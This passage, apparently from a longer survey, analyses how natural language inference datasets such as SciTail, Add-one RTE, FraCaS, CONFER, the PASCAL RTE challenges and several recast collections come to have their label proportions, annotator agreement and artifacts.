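Multiple Premise Entailment (MPE) also uses photo captions, but each premise is four captions that different people wrote for the same photograph. The hypothesis is a simplified version of another caption, either the fifth caption of that photograph or a caption of a different photograph.

*Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) describes using simplified captions as hypotheses instead of asking people to write new ones, as SNLI's makers did. The captions came from a denotation graph, a network that links detailed descriptions to more general ones, such as "a man playing an acoustic guitar" to "a man playing a guitar". The researchers also filtered the pairs by word overlap, and according to Poliak and colleagues, a hypothesis could share at most half its words with its premise. People then chose one of the usual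 three labels for each pair.

The most frequent label accounts for 42.4% of the test pairs and 40.2% of the development pairs, which makes MPE the most balanced of the three-way judged datasets in Poliak and colleagues' list. The two sources of hypotheses probably explain this balance. A caption of the same photograph is usually true of the scene, so it can be entailed by the other four captions, or neutral if it mentions something they leave out. A caption of another photograph is more likely to contradict the premise, as "A group having a meeting" does in one of the published examples.

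A different ratio of the two sources would therefore have changed the label proportions. A different overlap filter would have changed them too, since a hypothesis that repeats the words of a caption is more likely to be entailed by it. MPE is close to balanced because it mixes pairs that tend to receive different labels, even though nobody was given a label to write a hypothesis for.

### SciTail: how discarding pairs quadruples a label

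SciTail's premises and hypotheses both come from text that people wrote for other purposes. Khot and colleagues took 3,234 multiple-choice science questions and turned each one, with its correct answer, into a hypothesis by hand, such as "Stems transport water to other parts of the plant through a system of tubes". For each question, they used a search engine to find possible premises, searching a large collection of web pages and science texts for the words of the question and answer and retrieving up to 40 sentences.

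Crowd workers saw ten of these sentences at a time and decided whether each gave complete support for the answer, gave partial support, or was unrelated. Five people judged every sentence, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed. "Complete support" became "entailment", and "unrelated" became "neutral".

SciTail leaves out pairs in which the premise supports only part of the hypothesis. For example, it excludes the pairing of "Our Sun and other stars are in the plasma state" with the claim that plasma makes up the sun, other stars, lightning and the northern lights. Most three-way datasets would label this pair neutral.

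These decisions had a surprisingly large effect on the label proportions. Every row below has the same 10,101 entailments, but the total number of pairs falls from row to row.

| Sentences included | Total | Share labelled entailment |
|---|---|---|
| All those that workers judged | 115,564 | 8.7% |
| Those for questions with at least one supporting sentence | 60,818 | 16.6% |
| Those left after dropping partial and unclear cases | 27,026 | 37.4% |

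Entailments are scarce because the search step finds sentences that share words with the hypothesis, and most of these don't support it. Discarding pairs then more than quadrupled the share of entailments. About 43% of the questions had no supporting sentence, so the researchers removed them along with everything retrieved for them. Dropping the partial and unclear cases removed another 33,792 sentences. After these removals, 62.6% of SciTail is neutral.

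SciTail has no contradiction label. Khot and colleagues offered one in a trial, but workers hardly ever found a contradiction, so the label was removed to simplify the task. Contradictions would be expected to be rare, since all the hypotheses state correct answers to school science questions and few websites deny them. Using wrong answers might not have produced many more. When the researchers checked sentences retrieved for wrong answers, only 8% contradicted the statement or belonged to a faulty question.

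The share of pairs labeled entailment also varies within SciTail, from 36.5% in the training set to 39.6% in the test set and 50.4% in the development set. A program that always answers "neutral", the more common label in the training set, would score 60.4% on the test set but 49.6% on the development set.

Khot and colleagues kept the existing split of the questions so that researchers could also test question-answering systems on it. All the sentences for one question stay together, and the development set has just 121 questions. The average number of supporting sentences per question is similar in the training, development and test sets (5.6, 5.4 and 4.9), but the number of neutral sentences varies more (9.7, 5.3 and 7.5).

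### Add-one RTE: one inserted adjective

In Add-one RTE (ADD-1), the hypothesis is the premise with one extra adjective. *Most babies are little and most problems are huge* (Pavlick and Callison-Burch, 2016) examines when an adjective adds information. "Dog" does not entail "brown dog", but people readily infer "sandy beach" from "beach". The inference also depends on the noun. Someone who has a baby probably has a little baby, but someone who has control does not have little control.

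Poliak and colleagues say the Add-one hypotheses were made by inserting or removing adjectives. Pavlick and Callison-Burch did both in their wider study, but the Add-one task uses only insertions. This affects the proportions of the labels, because removing an adjective usually produces an entailment, as when "a girl in a red dress" becomes "a girl in a dress".

The choice of sentences pushed the labels further towards not-entailed. A trial with 500 adjective-noun combinations compared two kinds of premise: sentences from which the adjective had been deleted, and sentences in which the noun had never had that adjective. People then judged whether the version with the adjective followed from the premise.

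Workers said yes much more often for the first kind. If a sentence about investor confidence mentions "the U.S. system", a reader can work out that it means the financial system. The sentence "Wellers hopes the system will be fully operational by 2015" has no such clue. The researchers used only the second kind in the final dataset because they expected it to give a greater variety of relations and wanted to avoid a bias towards entailment.

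The sentences came from news, fiction, photo captions and online arguments, and the entailment relations varied by source. In captions, an adjective nearly always narrowed the meaning of the noun, while in online arguments, 36% of the adjective-noun combinations meant the same with or without the adjective.

### Why the development and test sets differ

Three people rated each pair on a scale from 1 (definite contradiction) to 5 (definite entailment), as in JOCI. The researchers averaged the three ratings. In the training and development sets, pairs with an average of at least 3.5 count as entailed and the rest as not-entailed.

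Pavlick and Callison-Burch used a different rule for the test set because they wanted only clear cases there. They labelled pairs averaging 3 or less as not-entailed and pairs averaging 4 or more as entailed, and dropped the rest. This left 330 not-entailed pairs (85.3%) and 57 entailed pairs (14.7%). In the development set, only 75.1% of the pairs are not-entailed.

A rough calculation shows how dropping unclear cases could create this gap. Of the study's 5,560 pairs, 4,481 are in the training set and 510 are in the development set. That leaves 569, and the final count is 387, so the filter appears to have removed 182. If the 569 had the same proportions as the development set, about 142 were entailed and 427 were not. The filter would then have removed 60% of the entailed pairs but only 23% of the rest. This is plausible if people who accepted an inserted adjective often thought it was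 only likely.

### What 87% accuracy means on a skewed test set

The best system that Pavlick and Callison-Burch tested in 2016, a recurrent neural network, was 87% accurate, while always answering "not-entailed" was 85% accurate. The difference is only about seven of the 387 pairs and could easily be due to chance. An accuracy of 87% would have been excellent on SNLI at the time.

A much simpler method did better. It gave each adjective the label that adjective had most often received in the training set. This scored 92%, almost as high as the 93% agreement between human annotators. None of the systems had even learned which adjectives usually produce an entailment.

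Accuracy is hard to read on such data because it weights each label by its frequency. If π is the share of entailed pairs, and *r*ₑ and *r*ₙ are the fractions of entailed and not-entailed pairs that a program gets right, then

accuracy = π*r*ₑ + (1 − π)*r*ₙ.

On the Add-one test set, π is only 0.147, so a program can miss most of the entailments and still score well. Of the three invented programs below, the first always answers "not-entailed", the second rarely answers "entailed", and the third answers "entailed" much more often. The last column shows what they would score on the development set if they got the same fraction of each label right as on the test set.

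| Program | Entailed pairs right (of 57) | Not-entailed pairs right (of 330) | Test accuracy | Development accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not-entailed" | 0 | 330 | 85.3% | 75.1% |
| Cautious | 17 | 320 | 87.1% | 80.2% |
| Ready to accept | 45 | 285 | 85.3% | 84.5% |

On the test set, the third program scores no better than one that ignores the text, although it finds 79% of the entailments. The cautious program ranks first, although it finds only 30%. On the development set, the third program outscores the cautious one. The cautious program scores seven points lower there than on the test set, even though it is no worse at recognizing either label.

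Averaging *r*ₑ and *r*ₙ avoids this problem, because each label then counts equally whatever its share. This average, called balanced accuracy, is 50% for the first program, 63% for the second and 83% for the third. To deal with the skew, Pavlick and Callison-Burch instead reported precision and recall for entailment alongside accuracy. Precision is the fraction of a program's "entailed" answers that are correct, and recall is the fraction of entailed pairs that it labels as entailed.

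## How do datasets made or judged by experts differ?

Experts have worked on entailment datasets in two ways. Some linguists write problems that each test one point of grammar or meaning, and label them according to a theory of how language works. Other experts judge pairs drawn from search engines, question-answering systems and similar software. Their task is similar to that of SICK's crowd workers, but they have more training and stricter rules for discarding pairs.

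### FraCaS: problems with reasons attached

A research project on computational semantics produced FraCaS and published it in January 1996. Each problem has one or more premises and a question, usually answered yes, no or don't know. Bill MacCartney later converted the problems to a machine-readable format and rewrote the questions as hypotheses. In *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, he counts 346 problems under nine headings: quantifiers (80), time (75), ellipsis (55), plurals (33), comparatives (31), anaphora (28), adjectives (23), attitudes such as belief (13) and verbs (8).

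Many problems come in contrasting sets. "Some delegates finished the survey on time" entails "Some delegates finished the survey", so the answer is "yes". But "No delegate finished the report on time" does not entail "No delegate finished the report", because someone may have finished late, so the answer is "don't know". The original report explains some of the answers, in this case by noting that a phrase like "on time" can be dropped from a positive statement but not from a negative one. The designers also stated background knowledge in the premises instead of assuming it. For example, one premise says that all people from Sweden are from Scandinavia.

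The answers are 52% "yes" (180 problems), 27% "don't know" (94) and 9% "no" (31), and the other 12% (41) are more complicated. These shares follow from the designers' plan. In one group of 16 problems about quantifiers, most go from a specific statement to a more general one, such as from winning the Nobel prize for literature to winning a Nobel prize. Twelve of the answers are "yes" and four are "don't know". The next group reverses the direction, and 11 of its first 14 answers are "don't know". When an inference fails in this way, the answer is "don't know" rather than "no", which probably explains why "no" is so rare.

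The 41 complicated answers include "Yes, on one reading". The linguists recorded this kind of ambiguity, which crowdsourcing would have settled by majority vote. MacCartney used his own judgment to turn these answers into standard labels and left some undefined. A Swedish version, *SweFraCas 1.0*, leaves out 41 problems because they had no definite answer. Without the 41 complicated answers, the English set would be 59% yes, 31% don't know and 10% no.

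Even the definite answers depend on the designers' views about meaning. According to FraCaS, if few committee members are from southern Europe, then few are from Portugal. That is right if "few" can include none. A reader who takes "few" to mean a small number, but at least one, would answer "don't know", because the committee might have no Portuguese members. FraCaS is less definite about whether there are great tenors who are poor, given that few great tenors are poor. Its answer is "Not many", which MacCartney coded as undefined.

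The diagnostic set of GLUE, a 2019 collection of language-understanding tests, also organises its examples by phenomenon. Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, list four areas that the set targets: the meanings of words, the relations between a verb and its arguments, logic, and knowledge of the world. FraCaS tends to supply the last of these in its premises. Tagging examples this way lets researchers score a program separately on each phenomenon, which they can't do with SNLI's labels alone.

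### CONFER: what 99.86% agreement means

Templates let experts produce far more than 346 problems. *Let's CONFER* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025) uses them to build 18,000 pairs about presupposition, which is what a speaker takes for granted. For example, "Mary failed the exam again" presupposes that she had failed it before. A presupposition normally still holds when the sentence is negated, but sentences with "if" are less predictable. From "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit", readers conclude only that John has a wetsuit if he dives, but from "If John flies to Toronto, he will bring his wetsuit", they conclude that he has one whether or not he flies.

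CONFER has five types of conditional, which differ in how the "if" clause relates to the presupposition. The two can be equivalent, either can entail the other, the "if" clause can merely suggest the presupposition, or the two can be independent. Two linguists designed prompts with a sentence template and examples, and the language model GPT-3.5 filled in the templates to produce 3,600 conditionals. A linguist checked these for grammar and plausibility. Azin and colleagues then embedded each conditional under a negation, a question and a statement of belief. They paired the original and its three embedded versions with the presupposition as the hypothesis, and also paired the original with a contradictory hypothesis, giving five pairs per conditional and 18,000 in total.

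A linguist labelled every pair, and a computer science graduate student labelled a fifth of them again. They agreed on 99.86%, so they differed on about five of 3,600 pairs.

These 3,600 judgments were far from independent. CONFER triggers presuppositions with either "again" or a possessive such as "his sister", and one of its five types uses only possessives. That leaves nine combinations of type and trigger, each with five kinds of pair, for a total of 45 patterns. If the label depends only on the pattern, the annotators needed to agree on 45 decisions and then apply each about 80 times. Their agreement is good evidence that the generated sentences fit the patterns and that the labelling was consistent, but it is weak evidence that ordinary readers would choose the same labels. Azin and colleagues call it an open question how people interpret presuppositions in such sentences. A better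 test of how ordinary readers label the pairs would use people who had never seen the five types.

The templates also largely determine the label proportions. One pair in five has a hypothesis written as a contradiction. Azin and colleagues describe the conditionals with independent clauses as entailments and the three types with a logical link as neutral. If every pair follows this scheme, and the "merely suggests" type is neutral too, about 18% of the dataset is entailment and 62% neutral. For their experiments, the researchers selected 13,500 pairs to better balance the types and labels.

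### Pairs from search engines and question answering

The Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, which began in 2005, had a more practical purpose. Their organisers wanted one test for an ability that many applications need, so they had annotators collect pairs that resembled the successes and failures of those applications. The 2005 challenge had seven settings, which PASCAL's proceedings describe:

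- For question answering, annotators took a passage that a system had retrieved and turned the question and its proposed answer into a statement. "Who is Ariel Sharon?" became "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister".
- For information extraction, they wrote out a relation that a program might look for. The sentence "Guerrillas killed a peasant in the city of Flores" received the hypothesis "Guerrillas killed a civilian".
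- For information retrieval, they wrote a statement as a search query and chose texts from the results that did or did not entail it.
- For machine translation, they paired an automatic translation with a human one. A correct translation gave an entailment.
- The other three settings were news reports of the same story, school-style reading comprehension, and paraphrases proposed by a program.

*Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation* (Poliak, Haldar and colleagues, 2018) reports that Glickman, one of the organisers, called this process "recasting" in his 2006 thesis. The word later came to mean mainly automatic conversion, but in the challenges people chose and judged each pair.

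*The second pascal recognising textual entailment challenge* (Bar-Haim, Dagan and colleagues, 2006) relied mostly on the output of real systems to make its examples more realistic. The third challenge used the same four settings as the second: information extraction, information retrieval, question answering and summarisation. In the summarisation setting, annotators often started from two news sentences with many words in common and cut parts of one until the other entailed it. For a negative example, they cut it differently, so that the other sentence did not entail it.

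The final 2005 set had exactly half true and half false pairs, as its organisers had wanted. The expert annotators also had to avoid making word overlap a reliable clue to entailment. Their selection removed the obvious link between high overlap and entailment but created a smaller one in the opposite direction, with more false pairs than true ones where overlap was very high. Some of the competing teams noticed this.

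### Agreement after the disputed pairs have gone

Later challenges kept the 2005 rule of discarding disputed pairs. In 2005, agreement before this step was about 80%, a kappa of 0.6. Three participating teams then independently judged parts of the filtered dataset and agreed with the gold labels on 91% to 96% of the pairs. Discarding the disputed pairs probably accounts for much of the higher agreement.

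The 2007 challenge used three judges per pair. Two judges agreed on 87.8% of pairs on average, with a kappa of 0.75, according to *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007). The organizers removed 19.2% of the pairs because the judges disagreed, and 9.4% of the rest because they seemed controversial, too hard or too similar to others. Disagreements usually arose because the hypothesis was slightly more specific than the text, or stated as fact what the text gave as an opinion.

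Discarding pairs that annotators disagreed on makes scores easier to interpret, since a program can't lose points for giving a label that a reasonable minority chose. It also removes the borderline cases, which require the finest distinctions. SNLI, by contrast, kept any validated pair with a three-to-two majority.

### When "unknown" became a label

Until 2007, the challenges did not separate contradicted hypotheses from those that were neither entailed nor contradicted. That year, NIST ran an optional task that did, using the 800 test pairs of the third challenge. NIST kept the 410 existing entailments and had its own assessors label the rest as either contradiction or "unknown", which corresponds to neutral (Voorhees, 2008, *Contradictions and Justifications*). About 51% of the pairs were entailment, 40% unknown and 9% contradiction.

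Two NIST assessors independently labelled each pair as entailment, contradiction or unknown, and they agreed on 83%. Of their 136 disagreements, 125 were between unknown and one of the other labels, and only 11 were between entailment and contradiction. Some were about how much readers should assume, for example whether Hollywood counts as Los Angeles. Voorhees considered labelling every disputed pair unknown, because disagreement is evidence that neither entailment nor contradiction clearly holds. This would have produced 45% entailment, 47% unknown and 8% contradiction. She also warned against arbitrary rules whose only purpose is to make annotators agree.

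The three labels moved into the main task in 2008. *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, 2008) reports 50% entailment, 35% unknown and 15% contradiction, overall and within each setting. *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues) gives the same figures for 2009. Such exact repetition suggests a quota, so the rise in contradictions from 9% to 15% does not mean that the later texts contradicted each other more often.

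The fifth challenge also included a pilot task without this balance. Annotators wrote hypotheses, such as "Seven submariners were onboard the AS-28", based on summaries of ten news articles about one topic. Three assessors compared each hypothesis with every sentence in the articles.

| Dataset | Pairs | Entailment | Unknown | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First challenge, 2005 | 1,367 | 50% | 50% (combined) | |
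| Third challenge, test set with NIST's labels, 2007 | 800 | 51% | 40% | 9% |
| Fourth challenge, 2008 | 1,000 | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Fifth challenge, main task, 2009 | 1,200 | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Fifth challenge, search pilot, development set | 20,104 | 4.0% | 96.0% (combined) | |
| Fifth challenge, search pilot, test set | 17,280 | 4.6% | 95.4% (combined) | |

Experts judged both the main task and the pilot, but entailments were more than ten times as common in the main task. Even the pilot's rate of about 4% is specific to its design, because its hypotheses came from summaries of the same articles. The organisers evidently preferred the pilot's more realistic setting. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues, describes a main task that used a real collection of documents, as the sixth challenge's did.

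### The price of expert pairs

For the main task in 2009, an expert could create and label about six pairs an hour. The organisers then discarded around 25% of the pairs for disagreement and another 20% for breaking the guidelines. Experts therefore had to create about 2,200 pairs to end up with 1,200, which meant about 360 hours of work, not counting the other annotators' time. At six pairs an hour, SNLI's 570,152 pairs would take one person about 48 years of full-time work, even if none were discarded.

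A dataset's small size matters most when researchers divide it by linguistic phenomenon. FraCaS has eight problems on verbs, so one mistake changes a program's score on that topic by 12.5 percentage points. A much larger crowdsourced dataset may still contain few examples of a rare construction, and nobody has labelled which examples those are.

Pairs from applications don't solve the coverage problem either. *Semantic Annotation of Textual Entailment (SemAnTE)* annotated the entailed pairs of the first four challenges for three kinds of modification, such as an adjective that narrows the meaning of a noun. At least one kind occurred in 81% of the pairs. The annotators agreed about these constructions only 68% of the time on average, so experts can agree that one text entails another and still disagree about which constructions are involved.

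### Linguists in a crowdsourcing loop

Parrish and colleagues tried to combine expert control with crowdsourced scale. They divided Mechanical Turk workers into three groups and gave them the same writing task as MultiNLI's workers, with sentences from *Slate* magazine. The first group, of 37, worked without expert guidance. The second, of 30, had instructions that linguists revised every week. The third, of 32, could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom. For five weeks, each group produced 3,500 pairs a week, 500 of which went to four other workers for checking.

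Between rounds, the linguists looked for words that occurred unusually often with one label and banned five to seven more. They also offered workers bonuses of 5 to 10 cents for optional challenges, such as writing a hypothesis that shared no content words with the premise or used only words from it. The bans and bonuses changed how workers worded their hypotheses, but workers still had to write one for each label.

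Involving linguists reduced the annotation artifacts. When Parrish and colleagues trained a model on the hypotheses alone, its accuracy rose in all three groups as data accumulated, but significantly less in the two with linguists (p = 0.049). Word overlap also became slightly less useful. A simple classifier using only the proportion of the hypothesis's words found in the premise beat the majority baseline by 9.5 points without linguists, 8.1 with them and 6.9 when there was also a chatroom. The pairs made with linguists were harder for people too, with agreement (kappa) of 0.64 and 0.63 in those two groups, compared with 0.71 without linguists.

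The models trained on this data in 2021 did not generalise better. Parrish and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups on MultiNLI, Adversarial NLI or the GLUE diagnostic set. Performance improved somewhat on HANS, a test of whether models wrongly treat word overlap as entailment, but only after the linguists had introduced the challenges about overlap. The improvement was statistically significant only for models that had already trained on MultiNLI.

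The experiment may have been too weak to show a broader benefit. Each group supplied only 15,000 training pairs, and workers attempted the optional challenges in 29% of the examples, or 21% in the chatroom group. It is also possible that experts mainly remove the faults they are looking for. Their help raised the cost per example by 31%, from 38 to about 50 cents, and adding the chatroom raised it to about 60 cents without measurably improving the data.

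## What happens when existing annotations are converted automatically?

Recasting uses a program to create entailment pairs and their labels from judgments people have already made for another task, which avoids most of the cost of having experts or crowd workers write or judge each pair. The program's rules often also determine the proportion of each label.

### How "recasting" came to mean automatic conversion

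Glickman used the word "recasting" for the manual work of the PASCAL annotators. White and colleagues started using it independently in 2017 and limited it to automatic conversion, as Poliak and colleagues recount in their paper on the Diverse NLI Collection, a large set of recast data. White and colleagues showed that a program could do such work well enough to produce large datasets.

Automatic conversion was meant to produce a dataset with the focus of FraCaS and the size of SNLI. If all the pairs come from annotations of one phenomenon, a program's score measures how well it handles that phenomenon.

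The Diverse NLI Collection uses "recasting" in an earlier, broader sense that includes conversion by hand. Its smallest part has 464 pairs about pronouns and gender, with human-written hypotheses.

### Semantic roles: ratings become statements

The SPR dataset builds on a theory the linguist David Dowty proposed in 1991. He described each participant in an event by its properties, such as whether it acted deliberately or changed, instead of assigning it a fixed role such as agent or patient. Reisinger and colleagues collected ratings of these properties in 2015, using sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*.

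White and colleagues illustrate the conversion with "The antibody killed the virus". An annotator answered 5, "very likely", when asked whether the antibody caused the killing to happen, so "The antibody caused the killing to happen" became an entailed hypothesis.

The same template can produce either label. For example, "He turned himself in to authorities in New York earlier this year" entails "He changes location during the turning", but "Later, he marketed glue" does not entail "He changes location during the marketing".

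White and colleagues mention twelve properties, but their table lists sixteen, and sixteen fits the size of the dataset. *Neural-Davidsonian Semantic Proto-role Labeling* (2018) counts 9,738 combinations of a predicate and an argument in the source data. Sixteen questions about each would give 155,808 pairs, close to SPR's 154,607. The same paper reports that a single trusted annotator did all the rating, so SPR's labels record one person's reading of each sentence, and nobody can calculate an agreement score for them.

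Each rating yields one hypothesis, so the annotator's answers determine the label proportions: 34.8% entailed and 65.2% not-entailed. These averages hide large differences between the sixteen questions. Poliak, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *On the Evaluation of Semantic Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, give the share of the most common label for each one. A selection from the test set shows the range:

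| Property of the participant | Share of its most common label |
|---|---|
| Was used in carrying out the event | 55.2% |
| Was aware of being involved | 60.9% |
| Was sentient | 75.5% |
| Existed during the event | 84.7% |
| Changed possession | 93.9% |
| Was stationary during the event | 96.3% |

The more common label for each property isn't stated, but the overall figure allows a good guess. If "entailed" is more common for "was used" and for existing before, during and after the event, and "not-entailed" is more common for the other twelve properties, the test set should be 34.6% entailed, which matches the actual figure. A program that always chose the more common label for each property would be right 74.7% of the time, about nine points above the majority baseline.

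It is also unclear whether the annotator's "not applicable" answers were removed. White and colleagues say they removed them, but Poliak and colleagues, who compared ten datasets, report that every property appears in exactly 956 hypotheses in the development set. Removing answers one at a time would have left some properties with fewer pairs than others. If "not applicable" became "not-entailed" instead, that label's share would have risen.

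### Pronouns: one right noun and one wrong one

DPR starts from a collection of sentences with ambiguous pronouns that Rahman and Ng published in 2012. People wrote the sentences in pairs, such as "The bee landed on the flower because it wanted pollen" and "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen". Both have the same grammar, but "it" refers to the bee in the first and the flower in the second, so a reader needs to know something about bees and flowers to tell which is meant.

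As with the bird and the pie, each sentence gives one entailed and one not-entailed hypothesis. For the first bee sentence, the entailed hypothesis is that the bee wanted pollen, and the not-entailed one is that the flower wanted pollen. White and colleagues report that 49.99% of the pairs are entailed. An exact half was impossible because the total, 3,661, is odd.

### Paraphrases: one word replaced

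FN+ builds on more earlier work than the other two. Its sentences come from FrameNet, a dataset that marks words that evoke a type of situation. In 2014, Rastogi and Van Durme automatically replaced these words with paraphrases from a large database. Many of the replacements were poor, so in 2015 Pavlick and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each new sentence kept the meaning of the original.

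White and colleagues labelled pairs with an average rating above 3 as entailed and those below 2.5 as not-entailed, and dropped those in between. Replacing "work" with "labor" in "So our work must continue" got an average rating of about 4, so that pair is labelled entailed. The pair "Friday had beautiful weather" and "Friday had beautiful forecast" is labelled not-entailed. Altogether, 43.5% of the pairs are labelled entailed.

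That share depends on the quality of the paraphrase database, where White and colleagues set their cutoffs, and the question the workers answered. The workers rated how well the new sentence preserved the meaning of the old one. If a program changed "The dog barked" to "The animal barked", a worker might give a low rating because some of the meaning is lost, even though the first sentence entails the second. The ratings therefore probably miss some entailments in which the hypothesis is more general than the premise.

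White and colleagues trained a neural network on each dataset in turn. It scored 80.5% on FN+ and 80.6% on SPR, but 49.5% on DPR, which is no better than chance. They concluded that pronouns were hardest for the network. But DPR had only about 2,000 training pairs, compared with more than 120,000 for each of the others, so its size may explain much of the gap. The network was also a small one from 2017 that learned mostly from these pairs, so its scores don't indicate how well current language models would do.

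### How templates set the proportions in the Diverse NLI Collection

Poliak and colleagues applied the method to 13 more sources covering seven phenomena, and got 570,459 pairs. The arithmetic behind the label proportions is simple. If each annotation yields *k* hypotheses, of which *m* are entailed, then

share of entailment = *m* / *k*.

The table gives the reported majority baselines for the test sets. It combines sources that cover the same phenomenon and use the same template.

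| Source annotations | Pairs | Hypotheses for each annotation | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities (2 sources) | 321,376 | One with the right category, one with a wrong category | 50.00% |
| VerbCorner: what happens in a sentence | 138,648 | A statement and its opposite | 50.00% |
| Event factuality (3 sources) | 47,720 | The event happened; it did not happen | 50.00% |
| Relations between people, places and so on | 25,132 | One, which people then judged | 59.53% |
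| Puns (2 sources) | 17,546 | Someone heard a pun; they did not hear a pun | 50.00% |
| MegaVeridicality: whether a reported event happened | 11,814 | It happened; it may or may not have; it didn't | 66.67% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 6,000 | The reviewer liked the item; they did not like it | 50.00% |
| VerbNet: roles of participants | 1,759 | A varying number | 53.66% |
| Gendered pronouns | 464 | Right or wrong referent, written by hand | 50.00% |

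For puns, the premise has the form "Kim heard that masks have no face value". The hypothesis "Kim heard a pun" is entailed and "Kim did not hear a pun" is not-entailed. If the original sentence is not a pun, the labels swap. Each premise therefore has one entailed and one not-entailed hypothesis, so *m*/*k* is 1/2. The sentiment and event templates work the same way.

MegaVeridicality has 3,938 sentences with three hypotheses each, which makes 11,814 pairs. Ten annotators read a sentence such as "Someone knew that a particular thing happened" and answered "yes", "maybe or maybe not", or "no" when asked whether the thing happened. Each answer makes one of the three hypotheses entailed and the other two not-entailed, so the not-entailed share must be 2/3, or 66.67%, which is exactly the reported baseline.

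Most of VerbCorner's templates have a positive and a negative version, such as "Someone moved from their location" and "Someone did not move from their location", but one has three, in which something good, neutral or bad happened. If the program had used all three for every sentence, fewer than half the pairs would be entailed. The baseline is exactly 50.00%, which suggests that the program used one true and one false version each time.

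The examples converted from VerbNet have no fixed ratio of entailed to non-entailed hypotheses. A program fills templates such as "*Agent* caused the *event*" with the right participant to make entailed hypotheses and with a wrong one to make non-entailed ones. From "Michael swatted the fly", it produces the entailed hypothesis "Michael caused the swatting". The number of hypotheses depends on what the verb's entry contains and on whether an automatic parser can match the entry to the sentence.

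The collection covers seven phenomena, but named entities account for 56% of its pairs and VerbCorner for another 24%. A single score for the whole collection would mostly reflect performance on those two. About 93% of the pairs come from sources with a baseline of 50.00%, so the collection must be close to balanced.

### Balanced labels can hide an unbalanced source

Suppose a source has annotations of 1,000 events, 800 of which happened. If the program writes only "The event happened" for each one, 80% of the pairs are entailed. If it also writes "The event did not happen" for each one, there are 1,000 entailed and 1,000 not-entailed pairs, and the majority baseline falls from 80% to 50%.

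The converted dataset keeps the source's imbalance, however. "Happened" is entailed in 800 of 1,000 cases and "did not happen" in only 200. A program that accepts every positive statement and rejects every negative one gets 1,600 of the 2,000 pairs (80%) right without reading the premises.

Poliak and colleagues found that "Hong Kong" appears 130 times in the training set of the named-entity data and is always a location, so a model needs only the name to judge a statement about its category. They suggest that this may be why a model given only the hypothesis did so well on that part of the collection. To avoid adding new biases, their conversion program chose wrong categories in proportion to how often a phrase had each category, but this did not remove biases already in the source.

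### A rating scale with its labels swapped

Relation extraction means finding facts in text, such as a person's birthplace. For this part of the collection, Poliak and colleagues took facts from Wikipedia's infoboxes and wrote 354 templates that cover 574 relations, such as "*Name* was born in *Place*". They then looked for sentences from the web that mention both the person and the place.

Many of these sentences don't support the fact. "Stefan had visited his son in Bulgaria" mentions Stefan and Bulgaria but doesn't imply that Stefan was born there. Human annotators therefore rated every pair on JOCI's five-point likelihood scale. Because the labels in the relation data depend partly on these judgments, no template fixes their proportions.

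The paper's main text reverses the conversion of these ratings. It states that ratings of 1 to 4 became entailed and 5 became not-entailed, which would make a "very likely" hypothesis not-entailed. The footnote to that sentence gives the sensible rule, which takes the three-way conversion used for JOCI and merges contradiction and neutral, so that only 5 means entailed. The appendix also treats ratings of 1 to 4 as not-entailed. The main-text sentence is almost certainly a slip, but it also appears in Poliak and colleagues' 2018 conference version, and anyone who rebuilt the labels from it would reverse them all.

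### Why neutral usually disappears

Most of the source annotations record only whether something holds, so a negative annotation doesn't distinguish between what the text rules out and what it leaves open. In SPR, for example, "Later, he marketed glue" leaves open whether the man travelled, so the hypothesis that he changed location would be neutral in a three-way dataset. Other SPR hypotheses are false, such as one that describes a campaign as sentient. SPR labels both kinds not-entailed, and a program can't reliably separate them afterwards. A low rating might help, but annotators rated how likely each property was, not whether the text was enough to decide.

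Templates that use negation have a different problem. If a reviewer liked a film, a program could label "did not like the movie" as a contradiction, but there would be no neutral pairs, since the source has only positive and negative reviews. "Not-entailed" therefore means contradiction in the sentiment data, but covers both neutral and contradiction in SPR.

The recast version of MegaVeridicality expresses uncertainty in the hypothesis instead of in a neutral label. For example, "Someone assumed that a particular thing happened" leaves open whether it did. In a three-way task like SNLI's, the hypothesis "That thing happened" would be labeled neutral. The recast version labels it not-entailed and pairs the same premise with another hypothesis, "That thing might or might not have happened", which is labeled entailed.

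The five-point ratings in the relation data would have allowed three labels, but Poliak and colleagues wanted two. Other recast datasets have neutral pairs, but their makers had to create them in a separate step. Keinan and Tsarfaty, for example, matched premises with hypotheses from other documents.

### Bad grammar and inherited mistakes

A program that fills in templates or swaps words can produce nonsense without detecting it. SPR contains "Me existed as a physical object", and in one DPR hypothesis a man could not understand his waiter "because the his waiter spoke Spanish". The annotator who checked 100 pairs from each dataset for White and colleagues also judged the grammar of the hypotheses, and found 96 grammatical in DPR, 92 in SPR and 77 in FN+. The figure for SNLI's human-written hypotheses was also 96.

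Bad grammar does more damage when it occurs mostly with one label, as it does in FN+. An unsuitable paraphrase is often the wrong part of speech, as when "That is the way the system works" becomes "That is the way the system creations". The new sentence loses the original meaning, so it gets a low rating and is labeled not-entailed.

Poliak and colleagues read 200 FN+ hypotheses and found that 78 of the 100 entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 29 of the 100 not-entailed ones. The gap is large, though these figures don't estimate rates for the whole dataset, because the sample was chosen so that a hypothesis-only model had labelled half of it correctly and half incorrectly. A program can therefore improve its predictions by judging whether the hypothesis is grammatical, without reading the premise.

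White and colleagues may have made this worse with their cutoffs. They dropped pairs rated between 2.5 and 3 because some hypotheses in that range that would have been labelled entailed had grammatical errors. This removed ungrammatical hypotheses from the entailed pairs but left others among the not-entailed pairs.

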